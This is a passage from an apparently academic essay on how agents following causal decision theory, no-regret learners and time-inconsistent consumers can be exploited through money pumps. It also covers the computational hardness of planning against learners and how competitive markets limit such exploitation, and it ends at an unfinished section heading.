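If the buyer picked a box by tossing a coin, the seller would predict correctly only half the time, and with a $3 prize the buyer would gain 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never gives the buyer a reason to prefer the coin toss, because by his own estimate it can't be better than buying the box that is more likely to be full. At most he is indifferent, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows the theory and loses money.

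Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who knows he will make it. This requirement would make the buyer randomise, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy the left box, the right one looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, he expects both to be full, so buying either looks better. But choosing between the boxes with equal probability is ratifiable.

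It matters whether the agent really randomises or only believes he is equally likely to make either choice. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) with the case of Carl, who must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted his choice perfectly and is waiting in the city he will choose. Under one version of ratification, Carl settles on beliefs of almost exactly 50% for each city. Suppose someone then offers him a truly random coin for $1. Only the coin would give him an even chance of escaping, but he has no reason to buy it because he calculates that he already has that chance.

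A seller can also penalise randomising by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Then no option is ratifiable. But this doesn't guarantee her a profit, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will keep his dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also let the seller watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin, or if a brain scan shows that he is choosing by a counting rhyme. Randomising would now cause him to lose money, so a causal buyer won't do it and faces the original offer again. They consider this no less realistic than predicting his choice. That seems fair for a coin, but detecting a counting rhyme in someone's head takes much more than predicting choices slightly better than chance.

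She could also do without surveillance by raising the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicions. If he thinks there is a probability z that both boxes are empty, he is sure to buy only if X is more than 2/(1 − z). To afford that prize, she needs

p > (1 + z)/2

A buyer who is 80% sure that the boxes are empty will buy only if the prize is above $10, so the seller must be right more than 90% of the time to profit. She must also know how suspicious he is. The option to randomise can therefore make exploitation much harder, even if the buyer never uses it.

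### Whether anyone can predict a causal buyer

Since any edge over chance is enough, a buyer who relies on being unpredictable must be completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people can manage this, and cite rock-paper-scissors, where players also try to keep their opponent from guessing their next move. By October 2020, an online bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that were not draws. A seller with 62% accuracy could offer a prize of up to about $2.60.

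The bot had advantages that the seller may lack. It could learn from an opponent's earlier moves, and its opponents may not have tried very hard. A seller with a single customer might know only general patterns, such as a tendency to pick the left box. If the buyer knew she relied on this tendency, he would buy the right-hand box.

A computer program that always gives the same output for the same input is a much easier target, because a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude from this that such a program can't follow causal decision theory.

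In the most recent defence of causal decision theory, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that following the theory can itself make people unpredictable. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. As soon as the agent leans towards one option, the other looks better. Neal imagines the agent pressing a button to switch between them until a hidden timer runs out. The final choice then depends on exactly when the agent pressed the button, which a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could affect. Neal concludes that predicting the choice with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts, and that banning randomising would amount to banning causal decision theory.

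Neal leaves open whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. It might, since a buyer who leans towards the left box has the same kind of reason to switch to the right one. But the seller needs much less than 80% accuracy, so the buyer's wavering would have to leave him almost equally likely to choose either box. If he leaned towards one box a little longer each time, she could profit. Neal is also mainly concerned with human beings, whereas simulating a program's thoughts may require only running a copy of it.

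If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent might wonder whether it is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study what causal decision theory then recommends. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gives itself a 50% chance of being the simulation should take only the opaque box, because if it is the simulation, that choice causes the predictor to put $1 million in the box. Its expected payoff is $499,500 higher than if it takes both boxes.

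The same idea does not make the buyer in the Adversarial Offer refuse. Suppose he expects both himself and his simulated copy to buy nothing. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference, because the real buyer won't buy a box. If he is the real buyer, both boxes contain $3 and he would gain $2 by buying one, so he wants to buy. In a variant that Cooper and colleagues discuss, the best policy is to randomise if the copies can do so independently, and otherwise to buy nothing. They acknowledge that their version of causal decision theory does not work well when agents can't randomise.

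### Whether the case is relevant

A defender of causal decision theory could accept that the offer is possible but argue that it doesn't matter because the theory was never meant for predictable agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this objection to complaining that someone tested a car underwater. They reply that predictable agents also need a decision theory, and that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show causal decision theory at its best.

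The seller in the Adversarial Offer makes money and so has a reason to seek out causal decision theorists, whereas few people would have a motive to become Newcomb's predictor, who gives away up to $1 million. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends causal decision theory against a related case, partly by questioning that case's "fantastic" predictor. This criticism has less force against a seller who needs to be right only 55% of the time.

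### Buyers who ask for better odds

Other defenders change what the buyer requires before he buys. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar problem in which the agent can take a safe option instead of either box. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who devised the problem, argued that causal decision theory recommends taking a box when the rational choice is the safe option. Solomon replies that the theory recommends a box only if the agent is risk-neutral.

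In the Adversarial Offer, the seller must predict more accurately if the buyer is averse to risk. A buyer who weighs losing a dollar twice as heavily as gaining one, and thinks each box has an even chance of being full, buys only if the prize is above $3. The seller can still exploit him, but must be right more than two-thirds of the time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could also avoid exact probabilities by giving each box a range and judging it by the lowest probability in that range. If the lowest is 40%, he buys only if the prize is above $2.50, so the seller needs more than 60% accuracy. If it is 25%, she needs more than 75%. The buyer is safe if his lowest probability is no higher than the seller's actual error rate, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, similarly argues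 that an alleged counterexample to causal decision theory fails if evidence can be too unspecific to support exact probabilities. But judging boxes by their lowest probability may expose the buyer to the pump that Elga and Gustafsson designed for agents who dislike unclear odds.

The buyer could instead follow on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday. This is a causal version of resolute choice, and it stops him from paying 20 cents, because buying nothing is clearly better than paying to cancel. It doesn't help in the original offer, which has no earlier choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer also don't see how a policy of his own would prevent the payment if his wife received Monday's offer and the couple shared a bank account and a decision theory. She would pay the 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes.

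In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz responds to Gallow and to Oesterheld and Conitzer. Schwarz thinks an agent with no ratifiable option should remain undecided, in a state where no option looks better than its present indecision. The exploiter can still make money if she can predict better than chance how the indecision ends. Schwarz's post *Dicing with death* adds that if the predictor can also foresee randomising, there may be no stable state for the agent to reach.

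### A cycle made by a predictor

Gallow shows that a predictor with 80% accuracy can give an agent that follows causal decision theory cyclic preferences among three boxes, even though the agent only wants money.

| Prediction | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes A | nothing | bill for $100 | $100 |
| The agent takes B | $100 | nothing | bill for $100 |
| The agent takes C | bill for $100 | $100 | nothing |

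If the agent can have only A or B, it thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected C. In that case, A is $200 worse than B. In the other two cases, A is $100 better. On average, the agent therefore considers A worth

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

more than B. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C and C to A.

An assistant asks the agent which box it wants, then offers to swap that box for the one the agent prefers, for $60. The agent pays, even if it knew the offer was coming, because the assistant has a matching offer for whichever box the agent names. The box it ends up with is worth nothing on average, so the agent loses $60, although it could have named that box in the first place. If the predictor's errors are evenly divided and its accuracy is r, the most the assistant can charge is $150r − $50. This is more than zero whenever r is above 1/3, so here too the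 exploiter only needs to predict better than a random guess.

The wavering that Neal describes is less of a problem for this exploiter, because the agent prefers A to B whichever it expects to take. But if the agent named its first box at random, the predictor could only guess, and the agent would have no reason to pay for an exchange.

Gallow advises causal decision theorists to accept the loss, and compares an agent that can't bind its future self to a group of people who each act rationally but together ruin a shared resource. Rabinowicz made much the same point about the married couple who lose money together.

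Gallow adds that evidential decision theorists also pay in some cases. In one, an evidential agent plays a version of Newcomb's problem on behalf of an orphan named Oliver. The agent can take box L or box M. Those who choose L get $90 on average and those who choose M get $20, but M always contains $10 more than L. Oliver has looked inside both boxes. If he told the agent what he saw, it would take M, so it gives up $60 of his money to keep him quiet. The organisers don't profit from this, because they collect $60 but pay out $90, whereas they would have paid out only $20 if they had let Oliver speak. To make money this way, an exploiter would have to charge for Oliver's silence while someone else filled the boxes.

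Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones, and argues that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories. This weakens the case for evidential decision theory, but it doesn't protect a causal buyer from a seller who tailors her offers to him.

### Several agents and no predictor

A seller with several similar customers may not need a predictor. In a forum discussion titled *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, one participant suggested using a game with many agents that follow causal decision theory, because a predictor would be hard to find.

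For example, a seller could put two copies of an agent in separate rooms and offer each a left or a right ticket for $1. A ticket pays $3 unless the other copy has bought the same kind. Each copy reasons that it can't affect what the other does and that at least one kind of ticket has at least an even chance of paying, so both buy. If they buy the same kind 75% of the time, the seller earns an average of 25 cents from each, as in the Adversarial Offer. If they always match, she earns $2 from the pair.

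The seller needs agents that are more alike than most people. If 60% of people pick the left ticket, two strangers choose the same ticket only 52% of the time, and causal agents who learned of the 60% would switch to the right. She also has to keep the copies from coordinating. If each copy knew that one of them would buy left and the other right, neither would want to change, and the seller would lose $4. Even different serial numbers could be enough for them to coordinate, if both copies followed a rule that odd numbers buy left and even numbers buy right.

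## How much computation exploiting an agent takes

A buyer who follows causal decision theory loses an average of 25 cents on each box he buys in the Adversarial Offer. If the seller came back every day, a buyer who relied on his past results instead would soon stop buying.

In the classic money pump, the agent's preferences stay the same, and the exploiter only has to work through a short tree of offers. When the agent learns from its results, each offer brings in money now and also affects how the agent responds later. To do as well as possible, the exploiter must therefore compute a plan for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The learners that computer scientists study in this setting have no cyclic preferences, and their only goal is a high total payoff.

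### Learning without regret

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the single best action every round, with the other side's moves unchanged. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does.

The best-known rule of this kind is Hedge, also called Multiplicative Weights Update. The agent keeps a total Sᵢ for each action i, which is what that action would have earned in all the rounds so far. It then chooses action i with probability

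e^(ηSᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηSⱼ)

The learning rate η determines how strongly the agent reacts to past results. Suppose it can accept or refuse, and η is 0.1 per dollar. It starts by accepting half the time. Once accepting has earned $10 more than refusing, the two weights are e¹ = 2.72 and 1, so the agent accepts 73% of the time. A $20 lead raises this to 88%. If accepting then loses money until the lead is gone, the agent goes back to accepting half the time.

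Such an agent is hard to pump in the classic way. If it can refuse every offer for free, refusing is one of the actions it compares itself with, so it can't go on losing a fixed average amount per round. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, give limits for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A pump that only moves money from the agent to the exploiter is such a game. If no round can cost the agent more than $1, their limits imply that an exploiter can take at most

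ln(m)/η + ηT/2

from a Hedge agent with m actions over T rounds. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and the best learning rate, about 0.012, this is $118, or 1.2 cents per round. Over a million rounds, with a suitably lower learning rate, it is about 0.12 cents per round.

A simpler learner, which always picks the action with the best record so far (follow-the-leader, or fictitious play), has no such protection. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which the exploiter shows *a* or *b*, and the agent wins $1 for guessing correctly and loses $1 for guessing wrongly. The agent can also sit out, for a reward so small that it only breaks ties. The exploiter alternates between *b* and *a*, starting with *b*. After each *b*, guessing *b* has the best record, so the agent guesses *b* and loses $1 when the exploiter shows *a*.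 The two guesses are then level again, and the agent sits out the next round.

The agent loses $1 every second round for as long as the game lasts, although it could have sat out every round. The exploiter needs hardly any computing power, but it must know the agent's rule. Against a Hedge agent with η = 0.1, the same alternation earns less than 7 cents every two rounds, because the agent spreads its choices almost evenly.

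### Giving goods away to sell them later

A seller can profit much more from a no-regret learner when there are gains from trade. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies. In their main example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, a fixed price equal to any of these values would bring in $300 on average, and no other fixed price would bring in more.

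Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1. The buyer uses a mean-based rule, such as Hedge, which rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value the item can have.

When the item is worth $1, the buyer always takes it. When it is worth 50 cents, buying gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. Buying stays ahead of not buying until the very end, so the buyer pays $1 about 150 times for a 50-cent item. When the item is worth 25 cents, later losses don't use up the early gains until round 800. The seller earns $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time.

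The total is $400 instead of $300. The seller can get close to $600, the items' full value to the buyer, by offering more possible bids and carefully timing the free and expensive periods. The buyer loses its gains from trade but is still no worse off than if it had bought nothing, so this is not a money pump in the strict sense.

The seller can fix this plan in advance, and the same plan works for any distribution of the buyer's values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers. The seller in that paper only needs to know that the buyers are mean-based, not which rule they use.

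But the seller does need capital. In the example she hands over 1,000 items, 600 of them before she has earned anything, whereas at a fixed price of $1 she would hand over 300. If each item costs her c dollars, the free period pays only when

400 − 1,000c > 300 − 300c, that is, c < 1/7

So an item that costs her more than about 14 cents is better sold at $1 from the start.

A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth to it loses less, but the seller can still earn $350 by setting a minimum bid of 50 cents for 400 rounds and then lowering it to 25 cents. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents because that bid has earned it more so far.

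Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer can't know whether high prices are a lasting change or a brief anomaly, so its behavior is less foolish than it may look. They also cite evidence that most advertisers bidding on Bing behave much like no-regret learners.

### Learners that hold the exploiter to its commitment value

An exploiter could also announce a fixed way of playing, possibly a random one, and let the agent choose its best response. The most it can earn per round like this is its commitment value, which economists call the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that, under mild assumptions, an exploiter can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. Whether it can get more depends on the learner. They give a game in which it can, with the exploiter's payoff first in each cell:

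| Exploiter plays | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter gains only when it plays Bottom and the agent plays Right. If the exploiter announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the agent would choose Middle. The exploiter's commitment value is therefore 0.

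Against a mean-based learner, the exploiter can play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the agent settles on Left, and Middle's total falls to −500. In the second half, Left's total soon drops below Right's, while Middle's takes all 500 rounds to catch up. The agent therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the exploiter earns almost 1,000 overall.

The agent has little regret in the ordinary sense, because playing Middle in all 1,000 rounds would have earned it nothing. But in the rounds when it played Right, playing Middle instead would have earned it 1 each time. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing each action with its best replacement in only the rounds when the agent chose that action.

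Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter can earn no more than its commitment value against a learner with no swap regret, or against any no-regret learner with only two actions. The two-action result covers an agent that can only accept or refuse, as long as its value for the good stays the same. In the seller's example, that value changes, so the result does not apply. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that, conversely, if a learner's swap regret stays high, then in some game an exploiter can earn a fixed amount per round above its commitment value.

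Braverman and colleagues propose a similar defence for a buyer whose values vary. The buyer should also avoid regretting that it didn't act as if the item were worth less. For example, when the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to act as it did when the item was worth 25 cents and stop at round 800. A buyer that learns to avoid this regret limits the seller to about $300.

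Both defences take time to work. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the exploiter's earnings can take a long time to fall to the commitment value, and agents need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several stages. An exploiter can therefore still make money from a careful learner if the series is short.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

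A simple plan is enough in the examples so far. In general, to find the best plan, an exploiter must work out how each of its moves will change the agent's totals and how the agent will then respond. Deng and colleagues express this as a steering problem with one dimension for each of the agent's actions, but leave open how to solve it.

Later results prove that no efficient method works for all games unless P = NP. A method is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Very few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that computers could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. All the results assume that the exploiter knows both sides' payoffs and the agent's learning rule, so the only difficulty is the computation.

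Assos and colleagues proved the first hardness result in 2024, for general-sum games, in which both sides can gain, against an agent that follows the leader. The exploiter must choose one definite action in each round. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within a fraction ε of the best total for every ε in time polynomial in the size of the game, the number of rounds and 1/ε. The proof builds a game from the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once. However, it shows only that it is hard to tell whether the exploiter can earn T or at most T − 1 in T rounds, and a difference of one payment would hardly matter to an exploiter.

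Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove a much larger gap against Hedge. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time exploiter that chooses definite actions will, in some games, fall short of the best total by more than cT, where T is the number of rounds and c is a fixed positive constant. The games are general-sum, with payoffs between −1 and 1, and the number of actions may grow as any fixed positive power of T, however small. Hedge's learning rate is 1/T^(1−α) for a fixed α between 0 and 1. The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2.

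In their July 2026 paper, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that planning against follow-the-leader is hard even in zero-sum games. Finding a plan that earns any fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard, and so is finding one within T^α of that total for any α below 1.

*Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, August 2026) examines games one step more complex than zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' payoffs add up to zero for every pair of actions, while in a rank-1 game their sum is the product of one number for the exploiter's action and another for the agent's. Computers can find equilibria of rank-1 games efficiently. But if the agent follows continuous-time Hedge, starting with equal probabilities, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the exploiter's best total payoff to within 1/10 in all of these games unless P = NP. This holds for payoffs between 0 and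 1 if the length of the game can grow polynomially. It also holds if the exploiter must use the same random mix of actions throughout, so the difficulty doesn't depend on timing.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) generalised the Hedge result in October. The theorem covers any fixed mean-based rule that sets the agent's probabilities from the history and drops lagging actions quickly enough. Unless P = NP, an exploiter in general-sum games can't guarantee a total within cT of what the best series of definite actions would earn, even if it tailors its algorithm to that rule and randomises in every round.

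They also prove that zero-sum games are easy for the exploiter when the agent is a no-regret learner whose responses the exploiter can compute efficiently. In each round, the exploiter plays the best reply to the agent's current probabilities. Its total falls short of the best possible by at most the agent's regret bound. This doesn't conflict with the July result, because follow-the-leader is not a no-regret rule and so doesn't limit what the best plan can earn in this way.

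### Profit without the best plan

All these theorems limit how close an efficient exploiter can come to the best plan, but they don't stop it from making a profit. The game in Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof illustrates the difference. The exploiter faces a network of points. It can spend some rounds "activating" a point, which draws the agent towards a matching action, and then collect money there. But if it activates two connected points, the agent may switch to an action that earns the exploiter nothing. The best plan therefore requires a largest set of points with no connections between them, which is hard to find.

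A single point is easy to find, however, and brings in about T/(6N), or one payment every 600 rounds in a network of 100 points. An exploiter that quickly finds ten unconnected points has a steady income ten times as large, though it can't be sure of coming near the maximum.

An exploiter can always fall back on its commitment strategy, which it can compute in polynomial time. If its commitment value is positive, this strategy makes money from any no-regret learner. If the value is zero, the exploiter needs a better strategy, though it may not need an optimal one.

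The hard games also have many actions. Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method for any agent that responds only to how often the exploiter has played each action, which includes Hedge. Its running time is proportional to

n²mT^n

where n is the number of the exploiter's actions and m the number of the agent's. With three actions each and 1,000 rounds, this comes to about 27 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. With ten actions each it is about 10³³, which is out of reach. If the agent remembers only recent rounds, another of their methods guarantees half of the best total, in a time polynomial in the length of its memory when the number of actions is fixed.

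Overman has an even simpler example. One of the exploiter's actions earns nothing but teaches the agent a response, and the other earns $1 whenever the agent gives that response. After a training period of length τ, the agent gives it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ητ)), so the exploiter earns

(T − τ) / (1 + e^(−ητ))

If the game lasts 100 units of time and η is 0.04, the best training period is about 20 units, which brings in about $55. The best fixed mix of the two actions brings in $50.

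Such gains may be small in ordinary games. When Ahmadi and colleagues drew payoffs at random and calculated the best plan against follow-the-leader, its average gain over commitment was substantial in zero-sum games but consistently low in general-sum ones. They ran 500 trials for each setting, but only with small games and few rounds.

An exploiter that doesn't know the agent's payoffs must play against the agent to find out which strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds this takes is polynomial in the number of actions against any learner with no swap regret, but exponential against mean-based learners, even though mean-based learners are easier to exploit.

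### How much more memory the exploiter needs

An older line of research measures the exploiter's advantage in memory. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, each of which determines an action, and the other side's action determines the next state. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how many more states one automaton needs to gain an advantage over another when they repeat a zero-sum game forever.

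Matching pennies is a simple case. Each side shows heads or tails, and the exploiter wins $1 if they match and loses $1 otherwise. If neither can predict the other, both break even on average. An agent with n states can defend itself by picking a random sequence of n actions and repeating it.

Ben-Porath proves that this defence works against a much larger machine. If the exploiter's number of states grows only as a power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, its advantage shrinks to zero as n grows. If the number grows exponentially at a high enough rate, the exploiter can win almost every round. Its machine identifies the automaton it faces and then plays the best reply. There are about 10²³ ten-state machines for matching pennies, and the machine in Ben-Porath's proof would need about 10²⁴ states to exploit them all.

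*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) gives the exact threshold for predicting an agent in matching pennies. If the agent has k states, the exploiter needs about 2^k, which is about 10³⁰ for an agent with 100 states. An exploiter just below the threshold, with about 1.999^k states, still wins nearly every round. The paper leaves open how long the exploiter takes before it can predict the agent.

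Ben-Porath also proves that an exploiter needs only n states if it knows which n-state machine it is facing. The huge memory requirements apply when the agent chooses its machine at random and keeps the choice secret.

### Traders with limited computing time

An exploiter with more computing power than the agent can also profit from what the agent hasn't had time to work out. Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An exploiter that has calculated the digit can offer a bet it is sure to win. The laws of probability require the agent to be certain of every logical truth, including what this digit is, so any agent with limited computing power violates them and is open to a Dutch book.

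*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker requirement. The paper treats the agent's probabilities as prices. For each mathematical claim, the agent buys and sells shares that pay $1 if the claim is true, so a probability of 10% means a price of 10 cents. The agent meets the requirement if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only limited losses.

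This criterion is still demanding, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. If a trader can identify a pattern efficiently and the prices never come to reflect it, the trader can keep making money from it. For example, if the agent always charged 5 cents for the claim that the next digit of π is a 7, a trader could buy one share a day and gain about 5 cents a day on average. To satisfy the criterion, the agent must eventually raise its price to about 10 cents.

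Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, which proves that such an agent is possible. But they call it impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to learn. A trader can also make a large profit before the algorithm learns, since the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

The equal-knowledge condition suggests another reason to limit how much the traders can compute. If an exploiter has calculated a digit of π and the agent hasn't, the exploiter knows something the agent doesn't, even if both know the definition of π.

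### Finding a cycle to exploit

An exploiter that relies on cyclic preferences must first find a cycle, perhaps in a customer's past purchases. *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, introduced an index of how much money an exploiter could extract from a consumer whose purchases are inconsistent, and suggested using the index's mean or median.

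Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) prove in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on that proposal, that the mean and the median are computationally hard to calculate, which makes them impractical for large sets of supermarket scanner data. The number of possible cycles gives an idea of why, since it exceeds a million for ten purchases and 10¹⁷ for twenty.

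But an exploiter needs only one good cycle, not an average over all of them. If it plans to repeat the cycle many times, it wants the one with the highest average payment per trade. Karp's algorithm, which Ahmadi and colleagues use to find repeating plans against agents with short memories, can find such a cycle efficiently. With a hundred options and the agent's maximum payment for each of 4,950 possible trades, this takes roughly half a million steps. Learning those payments would take much more work than the calculation.

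An agent may face a harder problem than the exploiter if it tries to remove its cycles by keeping as many of its past choices as possible and making the rest consistent with them. The largest number of choices it can keep is called the Houtman–Maks index. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate this index within any constant factor unless P = NP. The agent can still protect itself by giving up more choices than necessary.

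## Whether markets supply exploiters or shut them out

The exploiters described so far either have the agent to themselves or take turns trading with it. In many markets they would have to compete. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who thinks eating an apple will save her life. She would pay $10 million for one, but many farmers sell apples, so she pays the ordinary price. But if she thinks only one farmer's apples will work, and he knows it, her mistake will cost her a great deal.

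Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, study agents whose preferences change over time. They prove that if traders compete and prices balance supply and demand, no such agent makes a series of trades that leaves it with strictly less than it started with.

### A rival undercuts the pump

Laibson's slides include a worked case. A customer called Naif has three units of a good to consume on day 1, two on day 2 and one on day 3. Her preferences aren't cyclic, but each day she gives later days only half the weight of the present one. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes, she tries to maximise

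Day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

On day 1 an agent wants equal amounts for days 2 and 3, but on day 2 she wants twice as much for day 2 as for day 3. She is naive, so she doesn't foresee this change.

| Naif's amounts for days 1, 2 and 3 | One exploiter each day | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
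| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Each exploiter makes one offer that is just good enough for her to accept. She ends up with less on every day, and the two exploiters together take about a third of a unit from her original six.

Rival traders can stop the exploitation by offering Naif better terms. The first exploiter keeps 0.17 units, so a rival could offer her 2.94, 1.47 and 1.47 and still keep 0.12. Another could offer slightly more, until the traders keep nothing. If the same happens on day 2, Naif trades back to where she started without losing anything. The exploiters must know her preferences exactly to set their prices, whereas competing traders only need to quote a one-for-one rate.

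Competition protects Naif only if it lasts. If Naif met competing traders on day 1 and a single exploiter on day 2, the exploiter could still take 0.17 units.

A sophisticated customer with the same goods loses nothing, even when there is only one exploiter. She knows that on day 2 she will choose twice as much for that day as for the next, so she won't pay for an equal split. Her original amounts are already in the proportions she would end up with.

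She is less safe if she starts with 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units. A single exploiter could then profit by trading with her on day 2. On day 1 she would dislike the prospect of that trade, so she would give up as much as 0.33 units for his binding promise to stay away. This resembles the upfront pump, but here the exploiter's threat is believable without any commitment, since he would gain 0.17 units by carrying it out. Competition removes this pump too, because one trader's promise to stay away is worth nothing to her if others will come on day 2.

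Competition can still leave her worse off. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days. Laibson calculates that in a competitive market she ends with 3, 2 and 1, whether she is naive or sophisticated. She still has six units in total, so nobody has taken anything from her, but on each of the three days she would prefer the original amounts. She could avoid this by buying a contract that commits her to a plan, if she saw the need for it and no third party later helped her out of it.

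### What the protection depends on

In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) set out the assumptions behind Laibson and Yariv's theorem. The agent must know future prices, and those prices must not change. Its preferences must also be time-separable, meaning the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on how much the agent consumes on another.

*Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004) presents an earlier version of the theorem, which also assumes that trading is free. With transaction costs, Yariv and Laibson find pumps plausible only if agents mispredict their own behaviour. Naif is such an agent. Her two trades in the competitive market cancel out, so if each cost 0.01 units, she would lose 0.02 units. A sophisticated customer would foresee this and make neither trade.

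Laibson and Yariv also constructed an example of what can go wrong without time-separability. On day 1 the agent cares only about c₃. On day 2 it maximises

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 1/2, that the agent has one unit of wealth and that consumption costs the same every day. If it brings the whole unit into day 2, it will consume everything that day and leave nothing for day 3. If it brings only half a unit, it will save all of it. Consuming the other half on day 1 doesn't help, because that also makes it save less on day 2. A sophisticated agent therefore does best to throw half of its wealth away on day 1. Foresight causes this loss, and no rival can prevent it by offering a better price.

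Selden and Wei prove that competition also prevents pumps under a condition other than time-separability. An agent's tastes may change, as long as naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same consumption and an agent with unchanging tastes could also have chosen it. Naif's preferences meet this condition, yet a single exploiter can pump her, so her protection comes from the market she trades in.

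### Traders who know what customers will want

Competing traders may know more about their customers than the customers know about themselves. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden describes a café owner who hears a good weather forecast and buys extra crab, expecting people to come to the beach on impulse. One of these visitors had planned to tidy his shed that day.

Sugden illustrates the same kind of foresight with a "wine economy", a model he developed with Ben McQuillin. Every consumer starts with one unit of money and one unit of wine, to use over two periods. In period 1 consumers give money three times the weight of wine and plan as if this will continue, but in period 2 the weights reverse.

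If nobody anticipates the change, a unit of wine costs 1/3 of a unit of money in period 1 and 3 units in period 2. A single trader who foresaw the change could buy a little wine in period 1 and sell it back to the same people in period 2 at nine times the price. If many traders foresee it, they bid the early price up and the later price down until both equal 1. Each consumer then sells half a unit of wine in period 1 and buys half a unit back in period 2, at no loss.

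The traders only need to predict how tastes will change on average. They also need credit, because in period 1 they pay for the wine by promising money they won't receive until they sell it.

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, concludes that the overall effects of money pumps are benign in a competitive environment, even if people's preferences are unstable. This conclusion depends partly on his standard for judging markets, which is whether people have the opportunity to make the exchanges they want when the time comes. McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, defend competitive markets on similar grounds. Someone who sided with the consumer's original plan might judge the result differently, but would still have to agree that the traders make no profit from it.

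### Competition that ends with a signature

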